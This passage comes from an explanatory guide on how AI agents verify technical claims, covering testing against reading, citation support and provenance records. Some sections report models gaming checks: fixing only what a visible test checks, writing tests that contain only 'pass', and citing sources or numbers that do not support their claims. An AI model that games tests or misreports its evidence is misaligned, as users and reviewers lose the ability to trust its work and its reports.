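| Print a function's signature | The parameters and defaults in the copy that the program loads | What the parameters do, or which names a catch-all such as `**kwargs` accepts |
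| Run a small script | What a call does with particular inputs on this machine | What it does with other inputs or on another machine |
| Run the test suite | Whether the project still behaves as its tests expect | Anything the tests don't cover, or whether their expectations are right |

The first two checks take about the same effort, but a machine often holds several copies of a library, and an agent that opens the source files may read one that the project doesn't use. Printing the signature avoids this mistake.

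A type checker automates the first check by comparing a whole program with the type definitions. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, ran such tools on code from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The tools caught between 14% and 85% of the programs that used invented library features, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They also raised false alarms. On one set of tasks, the checker Pyright flagged programs by the larger models, but only about a third of the flagged programs contained an error. An agent should therefore check a reported error with a small script before rewriting anything.

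For command-line tools, the equivalent of a signature is the help text. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a program that checks a command against the tool's help text and manual in about 2.5 milliseconds, before the command runs. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones but also rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false alarm involved a real option that the program failed to find in the help text. Checking only the command's syntax and whether the tool was installed gave no false alarms but caught only half the errors. So a missing tool is a good reason for an agent to stop, but an option missing from the help text deserves a warning.

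A package registry can confirm that a name exists, but not that it belongs to the right package. Attackers register names that models tend to invent, so *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) describes a second check for warning signs such as a recent registration date and few releases.

An agent can't settle every claim by running code. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare dates to check the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. Similarly, a script can show that a function works today, but an agent has to read the maintainers' plans to learn whether they will keep it.

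### Running code compared with reading about it

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, compared testing with reading on the same 328 Python problems. They wrote the problems about documented changes in 26 libraries and tied each problem to an exact library version from 2014 to 2023. Most of the models had probably seen these versions in training, so the difficulty was in writing code for the right one. A solution counted as correct if it passed hidden tests with that version installed.

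In plain generation, a model answered once from memory. With documentation, a search system added three pages to the prompt. With test feedback, a model whose first answer failed a short visible test received the error and tried again.

| Model | Plain generation | With documentation | With test feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
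| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 52.1% | 64.9% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.8% | 37.8% | 67.7% |

Documentation raised these scores by 3 to 10 points, and test feedback raised them by 11 to 34. But the comparison is biased towards testing, because the search system found only about half of the relevant pages, while the visible test was correct and targeted the exact change being made. An agent in a real project rarely has such a test and must write its own.

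The models also sometimes fixed only what the visible test checked. After feedback, the gap between success on the visible and hidden tests grew for every model. With GPT-4.1, it grew from 0.6 to 13.4 points.

The agents in the study are closer to ordinary use because they chose what to search for and what to run. Misra and colleagues paired each of three models with each of three search tools, and tested every pair with and without a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. The sandbox raised the score for eight of the nine pairs, and by 9 points on average across all nine. Search alone helped little. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 44% to 47% with search and 45% without any tools, while GPT-4o fell from 49% without tools to between 24% and 34% with search, perhaps because it worked poorly with the agent program.

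An agent can keep reading when it should test. The coding assistant Zencoder, for example, had to calculate the modified Bessel function of order 0 in a project that used PyTorch 1.10. It searched the web three times to find out whether that version included `torch.special.i0`, and found no clear answer. It then wrote its own implementation, which was too inaccurate for large inputs and failed the tests. A one-line script, run with PyTorch 1.10 installed, would have shown that this version does include `torch.special.i0`.

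Most of these models are old. The newest results in the paper are 55.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and 43.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2, both in plain generation, and 36.3% for GPT-5 Mini working as an agent. Current models would probably do much better. Among the older models, scores on this benchmark tended to rise with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) now lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. Stronger models may gain less from both documentation and testing because they make fewer mistakes in the first place.

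### The rule for when to test

Suppose a test reliably shows whether a claim is right. The agent should run it when:

*chance of being wrong × cost of being wrong > cost of the test*

An agent that relies on a wrong claim loses the extra time it takes to find the mistake later. If finding and fixing the mistake would take 30 minutes and the test takes one minute, testing and not testing take the same time on average when the claim has a 1 in 30 (3.3%) chance of being wrong. The agent should therefore test unless it is more than about 97% sure the claim is right.

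At 55% confidence, the agent has a 45% chance of being wrong and would lose 13.5 minutes on average by going ahead without a test, so the one-minute test is clearly worth running. That holds even at 79%, the confidence the agent reached with the right documentation page, because the expected loss is still 6.3 minutes. The agent could have skipped estimating how reliable each blog was, since no plausible estimate would have changed the decision.

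Reading more makes sense when testing is slow. If the only test took 20 minutes, it would take longer than the expected loss of 13.5 minutes. Spending two minutes finding the right page would be better. If the page confirmed the value, the expected loss would fall to 6.3 minutes and the agent could go ahead.

Few tests are perfectly reliable. Suppose a test gives the right result 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. If an agent is 55% confident in a claim and the claim passes, its confidence should rise to 92% by Bayes' rule. That is still below 97%, so a second, different check may be worth another minute. Running the same test again would add little, because it would probably repeat any mistake.

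The rule also needs confidence figures that match how often the agent is right. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, had the small model Qwen3-8B rate its confidence in its answers to factual questions. Its calibration error was 0.618, which makes the raw figures useless for deciding whether to test a claim. Adjusting them to match how often earlier answers had been right cut the error to 0.029. A developer can make the same adjustment using a log of an agent's past claims and test results.

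Ding and colleagues also found that the model didn't adjust its testing to the resources required. In one task, it had to load a data file without knowing the format. It always tested its assumptions before running the code, even when running the code straight away would have used fewer resources, and training it to maximise its score didn't change this. When the researchers added estimated probabilities for each format to the prompt, its choices began to reflect the resources each option required. The final score after training rose only slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268.

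Agents that write more tests don't reliably solve more problems. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the tasks and solved 359 of 500. When the prompt told it to write them, it did so for nearly all the tasks, produced 20% more text and again solved 359. When Kimi K2 Thinking was told not to write any, it read 49% less text and solved 13 fewer tasks, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

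These agents could run existing tests and short commands, so the study doesn't show that running code is useless. It suggests that an agent should use a test to address a particular doubt, as the visible tests in GitChameleon did, instead of writing tests out of habit.

### When a passing test misleads

A deprecated call can still run but give the wrong result. In one GitChameleon problem, GPT-4o mini had to scale the smoothing of a chart by 1.5 in version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. The model used the old parameter `bw`, which that version still accepts with a warning. But seaborn treats the number as the amount of smoothing, not as a multiplier, so the chart comes out wrong. An agent should read warnings as well as errors. In Python, it can run a script with `-W error`, which turns warnings into errors that stop the program.

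A test can also pass without testing anything, like the stale test command in the pyflow project. Misra and colleagues decided against using Claude Code to write hidden tests for their benchmark because its tests typically contained only `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing, and so would succeed whatever the code did.

Tests that models write are often wrong, even when they have real content. *REAgent* (2026) counts a set of tests as correct if it reproduces a known bug, passes once the bug is fixed, and doesn't fail on behaviour that should stay the same. Only 13% of the tests written without guidance met this standard, compared with 23% to 46% of those written with the paper's method. The imperfect tests still helped the agents fix more bugs.

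Before trusting a passing test, an agent should check that the test fails when given a value known to be wrong. If it still passes, it isn't testing the claim.

A failed test can also mislead. *Echo* (2026), which describes a system for writing tests that reproduce reported bugs, attributes many failures to the environment rather than the test. A missing package or a blocked network connection can make a test fail even when the documentation is right, so the agent has to read the error message before it rejects a claim.

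Even a good test only shows what happens in the environment where it runs. A sandbox may have a different library version from the live system, less data, wider permissions or no connection to the live service. The sandbox in GitChameleon contained exactly the right versions, but an agent can't assume that elsewhere. Before applying a result to a live system, the agent should check that the versions and settings the claim depends on match those in the sandbox. If it can't see them on the live system, it should treat the claim as tested only in the sandbox.

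### Actions that an agent can't try safely

An agent can't safely test a claim by deleting records, sending a message, making a payment or changing a live database. It can instead count the records that a delete command would match, apply the change to a copy, or use a dry-run option, which reports what a command would do without doing it.

An agent can also choose a form of action that fails visibly. Althoubi tested ways of editing a file that had changed since the agent read it. When the file had shifted by one line, edits that gave line numbers silently changed the wrong lines in 99.1% of cases. Edits that quoted the text to replace, and required a single exact match, never did this. They failed instead, so the agent could read the file again.

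If doubt remains, what the agent should do depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a 60-day-old shipping address. The agent can reasonably send routine documents there without checking. Before sending something valuable, it should confirm the address, and if it can't, it should decline to ship.

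Wang and colleagues show that when a check is imperfect, an agent should decline without running it if the risk is above a certain level. For example, a claim held at 55% still has an 8.3% chance of being wrong after it passes the 90% reliable test. If asking the user takes 10 minutes, and a mistake would waste more than 120 minutes (10 ÷ 0.083), asking is better than going ahead even after a pass. The agent would then have to ask whatever the result, so running the test wastes time unless it would help the user decide.

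The researchers tested a system based on this reasoning in simulated tasks where some of the agent's stored facts had become outdated. An agent that ran every available check still had a rate of 23.7% on their measure of harmful approvals. Their system, which weighed the remaining risk after each check, reduced that rate to zero with fewer checks. But it approved only 44% of the proposed actions, compared with 63% for the agent that ran every check. Much of its safety therefore came from declining more actions.

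An agent should ask the user before taking an action it can't undo if the action depends on a claim it could test only in a sandbox, or not at all. It should include what it has already checked. For example, it could write, "According to the manual, this command keeps backups. I confirmed that on a test copy running version 4, but I can't see which version the live server uses." The user then knows to look up the server's version.

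### When a research agent can't run the experiment

A research agent usually can't repeat a clinical trial or a month of model training, but it can test parts of the paper.

An agent should recompute the figures a paper reports, because this takes minutes and often reveals a discrepancy. For example, Misra and colleagues write that test feedback raised success by about 10% to 20%, but subtracting the scores in their tables gives gains of 6 to 34 points. An agent that quotes the paper should use the tables, because they contain the individual results.

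The agent can check formulas in the same way. The paper explains that Zencoder's Bessel function failed because it used a rough approximation for large inputs, and suggests multiplying the result by 1 − 1/(8*x*). A short script shows that this makes the approximation worse. For an input of 20, the result goes from 0.64% too low to 1.26% too low. The sign is wrong, since the standard formula has 1 + 1/(8*x*). Even with the right sign, the error is about 0.02%, which is more than the test allowed.

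Recomputing can show that a paper contradicts itself, but not that its data are sound. Invented measurements can have a perfectly correct average.

An agent should trace a number to its first source. As of April 2026, Misra and colleagues' benchmark website listed OpenAI's o1 as the best model in plain generation, with 51.2%. That was the top score in their 2025 preprint, but the version published in July 2026 adds Gemini 3 Flash at 55.2%. Both measurements are correct, but the claim that o1 is the best is out of date. An agent that found 51.2% on several websites could trace the number to the preprint and count the websites as one source.

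The agent should look for replications and check who ran them and what they changed. Althoubi repeated his editing experiment on a second codebase and got nearly the same error rates. This makes it less likely that the result depended on the first set of files, but he used the same method both times, so any flaw in it would affect both results. The finding that coding agents follow written conventions over existing code has stronger support, because Xu and Wu reached it separately from Mohammadi and colleagues, and the two groups used different projects and instructions.

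If an agent finds no replication of a result, it should attribute the result to the team that reported it. Other researchers may not have tried to replicate it, especially if it is recent, so the lack of a replication isn't evidence against it.

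## Do the citations agents give support what they say?

Citations from research agents usually lead to a real page on the right subject, but the page often doesn't support the statement beside it. Even when it does, the statement can be wrong because the page is out of date. Checking a citation therefore involves four questions:

1. *Does the link open?*
2. *Is the page relevant?* It should be about the same subject as the statement.
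3. *Does the page support the statement?* It should contain the specific fact, number or condition.
4. *Is the page current and correct?* For software, it also has to describe the version in use.

### What the usual measures leave out

Most tests of research agents measure citation recall, citation precision or both, including 10 of the 12 benchmarks compared in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines recall as the share of statements that the cited sources fully support, and precision as the share of citations that at least partly support the statement they accompany. If a report makes ten statements and the cited pages fully support seven, its recall is 70%. If nine of its twelve citations give some support, its precision is 75%.

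Neither measure tests whether the cited page is correct. An agent that accurately copies an outdated value from an old manual scores 100% on both. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a support-checking program on 843 medical questions with known yes-or-no answers. Its verdicts matched those answers barely more often than chance. The researchers expected this, because the program only compares a statement with a passage.

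More detailed schemes can have the same gap. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a cited law or case exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the statement. None of these checks covers whether the law is still in force.

### A supported statement that is wrong

Suppose a project uses version 1.5 of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Someone asks an agent how many decision trees `RandomForestClassifier` builds by default. The agent answers 10 and cites the official documentation for version 0.19.

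| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the link open? | Yes, because the maintainers keep old documentation online |
| Is the page relevant? | Yes, it describes exactly this classifier |
| Does it support the statement? | Yes, it gives the default as 10 |
| Is it current and correct for this project? | No, the maintainers raised the default to 100 in version 0.22 |

The code runs either way, so the user might report an experiment with 10 trees when the program built 100. If the agent had answered 100 and cited the same old page, the answer would have been right, but a support checker would have rejected it.

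*SourceBench* (2026) is unusual in scoring how fresh a source is. It relies mainly on dates and gives the top score to a page updated within the past year. That would help with technical references, but a recently updated page may not match the installed version.

### Working links, weak support

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, published in May, tested 14 models on the first three questions. Each model worked as an agent with web search and wrote reports on research questions from a set of 130. The researchers scored the citations in four steps:

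1. A program finds the citations from the report's formatting, whether they are numbered references, footnotes or links. This step doesn't use a language model.
2. The program splits the report into sentences and pairs each one with its citation. A citation at the end of a passage also counts for the earlier sentences in that passage that have none.
3. The program fetches each cited page. If the page loads, the link works.
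4. A language model judges whether the page is on the statement's topic and, separately, whether it supports the facts in the statement. If the page contradicts a fact, leaves it out or leaves it uncertain, the statement counts as unsupported.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
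| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39% to 77%. The three open-weight models produced a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but they aren't necessarily better at this, since Opus 4.6 scored more than 20 points below the older Opus 4.5.

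The true rates of support may be higher than measured. The agent may have meant a citation at the end of a passage to cover only the last sentence. The model that judged relevance also saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the support check used the same shortened text. Goo and colleagues warn that shortening pages this way can make the share of unsupported citations look several times larger. In a long manual page, the relevant parameter may come well after the cutoff.

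### Why more searching can mean weaker citations

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. The table shows how often the cited page supported the statement.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of statements supported by their citations fell by an average of 42 percentage points between the lowest and highest limits on calls, while the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that models given more pages find it harder to combine the facts accurately. But an agent limited to two calls may also write a shorter report with more general statements, which are easier to support. The paper doesn't give the number of statements at each limit, so 78.6% could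 mean as few as 11 out of 14. Support fell for both models, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

Li and colleagues found that giving Qwen3.6 Plus a tool for searching laws slightly raised both the amount of evidence in its legal research reports and the reliability of its citations. Adding a tool for searching court cases raised the evidence score further, from 0.34 to 0.49, but lowered the reliability score from 0.80 to 0.74.

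Agents should record the source of each fact when they read it, then compare each finished statement with the page it cites. They shouldn't search less to avoid citation errors, because they already tend to rely on outdated memory when they could look something up.

### Which step introduces the mistake

Many research systems divide the work among several models. A searcher retrieves and condenses pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) traces citation mistakes through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

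They compared sentences written at each step with the text that the step had received. This way, a step that faithfully repeats an earlier mistake doesn't get the blame for it. They counted four kinds of mistake in written text:

- *Invented content*: the input doesn't fully support the sentence.
- *Uncited input*: the input supports the sentence, but a necessary part of that input had no citation.
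- *Dropped citation*: the input had a citation and the sentence has none.
- *Incomplete citation*: the sentence has a citation, but it doesn't cover all the input the sentence relies on.

The table shows the share of sampled sentences or excerpts with a mistake, based on 20 research tasks.

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copying excerpts | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
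| Searcher, summarising | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, drafting chapters | No such step | 61.6% | No such step |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Mistakes were least common when a step handled one page at a time. The searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarised single pages, while AI-Q's summarised all the results of a query together. AI-Q also used GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator but the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B as its researcher, so the researcher's high rate of mistakes may partly reflect a weaker model.

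Hirsch and colleagues also worked backwards from unsupported sentences in the final reports to find where the errors came from. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of these errors in AI-Q, all of them in TrajectoryKit and 52.6% in MS-Agent, where the reporter introduced the rest. These figures may overstate the orchestrator's share, because the tracing stops at the last step that made a mistake. If the researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled a fact, the method counts only the orchestrator's mistake.

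In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most of the orchestrator's errors involved citations rather than invented content. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, which used the small model gpt-oss-20b throughout, 95% of the errors were invented content, often a precise statistic cited to a page that didn't contain it.

In one AI-Q case involving technical documentation, the researcher agent invented a procedure for resizing a group of servers on a schedule in Google's Kubernetes service. The procedure used command-line options that don't appear on the official page the agent cited. The orchestrator rewrote this as a vaguer sentence and kept the link. That sentence matched the notes the orchestrator had received, so only checking the official page could reveal the problem.

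The researchers tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. Giving the orchestrator original excerpts instead of the researcher agent's notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised them to 69.6% and 91.0%. Report quality didn't change significantly. The standard errors for recall were 3 to 4 points, so chance may account for some of the recall gains. Passing on excerpts is the better choice for technical references because exact names and values then reach the model that writes the answer.

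### Real numbers with the wrong meaning

An agent can report a real number but misstate what it measures. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) examines this problem in papers written by AI research agents. Nine agents each worked on 15 open scientific problems, and the researchers had access to their code, logs and result files.

They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, of which 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors. Of the 211 reported results, they traced 158 to the right source. Another 47 were real values taken from the wrong place, and 6 had no source in the files. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers were misattributed, or 81% after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. The examples include:

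- An error of 0.045 for a proposed method was actually a standard deviation from a different experiment.
- A score of 0.9992 for a proposed method belonged to the baseline in the comparison.
- A "multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

Simply searching the files for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results. The researchers therefore built a checker that also uses the surrounding words:

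1. It finds entries in the result files that round to the reported number.
2. It scores how well each entry's label matches the text around the number. The score is *shared words ÷ √(distinct words in either × words in the text)*. If the text has 8 words, the label has 6 and they share 4, there are 10 distinct words and the score is 4 ÷ √80, or 0.45. The minimum is 0.12.
3. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the real number only if that scores higher than all of them.

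For example, one paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained the value 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`, so the checker certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result.

The researchers fixed the certification thresholds before labelling any numbers, and the labellers didn't see the checker's verdicts. Two people independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94%. The checker certified 85 results, of which 78 (92%) were traceable, including 27 of 29 in papers set aside for the final test. Both labellers were on the research team, and all the papers came from one benchmark, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

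The checker certified only about a quarter of the results. Most of the uncertified results were also traceable (57% in the final test and 72% in the earlier sample), so an uncertified result needs a closer look but shouldn't count as an error.

A manual page may list a connection timeout of 10 seconds next to a read timeout of 60 seconds. If an agent swaps them, searching the page for the numbers won't catch the error, because both are there. The agent should quote each parameter's name with its value and check that they belong to the same entry.

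### How reliable are automatic judges?

Nearly all large tests of citations use a model to judge whether a source supports a claim, and the model's judgments often differ from people's. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human experts 69% of the time on citation recall and 75% on citation precision, and was usually more lenient. Hirsch and colleagues' method, which used GPT-5 mini as the judge, chose the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 judgments by hand to calibrate their judge but don't report how often it agreed with people.

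Judges also disagree with each other. Goo and colleagues ran five judges on the same reports, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. On a separate set of statements labelled by people, the most lenient judge accepted 90% of the supported statements but also 46% of the unsupported ones. The strictest rejected 97% of the unsupported statements but accepted only 25% of the supported ones. So many of the citations counted as unsupported in the 18% figure probably did support their claims. Rates from two papers aren't comparable unless both used the same judge and method.

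A scoring method that works well on one kind of text can fail on another. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic methods on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One method scored 0.90 on short claims but 0.53 on a set of long answers. They also had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 examples. The two models agreed closely with each other but only moderately with people, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right.

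Judges tend to miss wrong citations that are nearly right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same text and evidence that the people had seen. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Combining Claude with the checker worked better. In the part of the sample not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

A yes-or-no judgment can also miss that an agent left out a condition. If a manual describes an option as safe for read-only databases, a judge may accept it as support for the claim that the option is safe. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) uses a five-level scale to catch such distortions, including missing qualifiers and reversed claims.

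A judge given only the statement and the cited page has no way to check which version of the software the project uses, so a program should first filter out pages for other versions.

Developers should test a judge on mistakes that resemble those in their own documentation. Goo and colleagues set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsupported citations in a test with fairly obvious mismatches. The same threshold caught only 37% when the passages were closer to the topic but still didn't support the statement. For software documentation, the test should include passages about neighbouring parameters, adjacent versions and functions with similar names.

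## How should an agent show users where its information came from?

An agent should put the evidence for an important claim in the answer itself, because most people don't open links. For a technical claim, the agent should quote the passage, name the version it describes, and state whether the agent tested the claim. A bare link can make an answer look more trustworthy even when the linked page doesn't support it.

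### Links and trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, such as gun control and adult vaccines. Some participants saw the answers with links, and others saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness. Links raised the average rating by 0.09 points.

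The researchers also replaced one link in some answers with a link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Ratings fell by only 0.02 points, which may be due to chance. Participants had to open that link to notice the fault, so the result shows that people rarely catch a bad link. It doesn't show that they would accept one after checking it.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial in which 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and rated the answers. Answers with links got higher ratings than answers without, even when the links were random ones taken from other people's questions, though relevant links did better than random ones. Five links did no better than one.

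Answers with more citations tended to get more votes in *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of a public website where people compared two AI answers and chose the one they preferred. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a model check whether each cited page supported the statement beside it. Irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning as supporting ones (0.27 compared with 0.29 on the study's scale). These are only correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

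A larger experiment found even weaker effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Adding source icons made no significant difference to trust, though participants couldn't click on the icons. Participants were also poor at spotting errors. On average, they rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63, although one incorrect answer recommended a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high.

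Links therefore seem to raise trust slightly at most. The bigger problem is that readers often can't tell when an answer is wrong, and few open the linked page that could show the error.

### How often people check

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a source link inside Google's AI summaries about 1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. In the trial by Ding and colleagues, participants used the mouse to check a citation for 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because they already doubted them.

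Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat products. Even so, the students clicked on at most about 12% of the references in any product. They hovered over references more often, up to about 22% of the time, which suggests that a preview gets more attention than a link.

People may check in other ways. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US users, and about 96% said they verified AI answers at least some of the time, most often by searching the web. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool when given several. But some of the participants with the most trust in the chatbot used it to check its own answer.

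Many chatbot answers don't link to their sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 replies in shared chatbot conversations, each paired with the user's next message. Where the user was responding to a claim that could be checked, 31.9% of the replies mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The true share of answers with links may be higher, because the saved conversations don't preserve every source the user saw. Still, a phrase such as "according to the official documentation" isn't evidence unless the reader can find the page.

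### Do programmers behave differently?

Code reviewers report being stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people who review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Of these, 61.1% said they required more evidence when AI had written the change. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would withhold approval from an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% who would do so for a human-written one.

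Reviewers may not behave the way they report. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect, but the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In a laboratory study of 28 students, however, knowing that a model had written the code changed how they inspected and repaired it.

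These experiments varied the label for who wrote the code, not the sources that came with it. It is still unknown whether a link to documentation makes programmers more likely to accept wrong code.

The links an assistant provides with code may not be the code's sources. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) examined links from Gemini and Bing CoPilot. Many were broken, unrelated to the request or about another programming language. The two assistants offered the links as further reading, and often none of the linked pages contained code that the answer was likely to have come from.

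### The provenance record

A user needs to know what the agent relied on, whether it applies to the installed software and how the agent checked it. For the question about scikit-learn's default number of trees, in a project with version 1.5.2 installed, a full record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | `RandomForestClassifier` builds 100 trees by default |
| Source | Official scikit-learn documentation, with a link to the entry for this class |
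| Passage | "n_estimators: int, default=100" |
| Version described | 1.5 |
| Version in use | 1.5.2, read from the installed package |
| Date | Documentation for a 2024 release, opened on 5 December 2026 |
| Correction status | Raised from 10 to 100 in version 0.22; no later change found in the changelogs up to 1.5.2 |
| How established | Read in the documentation, then tested by printing the installed class's signature |

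The user normally needs only one line of this:

> 100 trees by default (scikit-learn 1.5 documentation; confirmed in the installed version, 1.5.2).

If the agent had relied on the old manual, the line would be "10 trees by default (scikit-learn 0.19 documentation; not tested; 1.5.2 installed)". The user could see the version mismatch from the line itself, which an ordinary citation wouldn't show.

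Quoting the source passage saves the user a click and makes it harder to attach a correct number to the wrong parameter. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, participants preferred excerpts linked to particular claims because these took less effort to check. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a similar result from another eight people, who found that the extracted evidence contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. Both groups were very small. The agent should also quote any condition that limits the claim, such as "for read-only databases".

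"How established" can have more than one value:

- *Read* means that the agent opened the source and found the claim there.
- *Tested* means that it ran a check. The record should name the check and the environment, because a result from a sandbox may not apply to a live system.
- *Remembered* means that the claim came from model memory. The source field should then stay empty.

If an agent answers from memory and then finds a page that agrees, it shouldn't present that page as the source of the claim. In the trial by Ding and colleagues, even the relevant links came from a web search the researchers ran after GPT-4 had answered. The agent can record the claim as "remembered, then read", which is accurate and still gives the user a page to check.

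A description of how the agent checked a claim is more useful than a confidence percentage. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues understood percentages in several ways, including as the chance that the answer was right and as the share of it that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. A statement like "Confirmed in the installed version" is harder to misunderstand, and a reviewer can repeat the check.

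Ordinary software should record the address, the time of access, the installed version and the text of the passage, because a model can get any of these wrong. The model still has to link each claim to the right record, and should do so as it works. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) describes an attempt to reconstruct these links from logs afterwards. In eight runs, the researchers could link only 125 of 364 marked points in the final reports to earlier steps, and they stopped the work because the method couldn't trace how the agents had used evidence.

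### A proposal for auditable research agents

A long research report needs more than a record for each claim, because a conclusion may combine several sources. In February 2026, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, proposed that research agents store this reasoning as a graph with three kinds of entry:

- A *source* contains an address, an excerpt and the time of retrieval.
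- A *reasoning step* contains an inference, its type (such as deduction or synthesis) and the name of the model that made it.
- A *claim* contains a statement and its place in the report.

Links between entries show whether one supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. Each "supports" link also has a strength from 0 to 1. A reader checks a claim by following the links back through the reasoning to the sources.

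The proposal includes four measures. The last column applies them to an invented report.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims | 8 of 10 claims, or 0.8 |
| Soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough ÷ all citations | 9 of 12 citations, or 0.75 |
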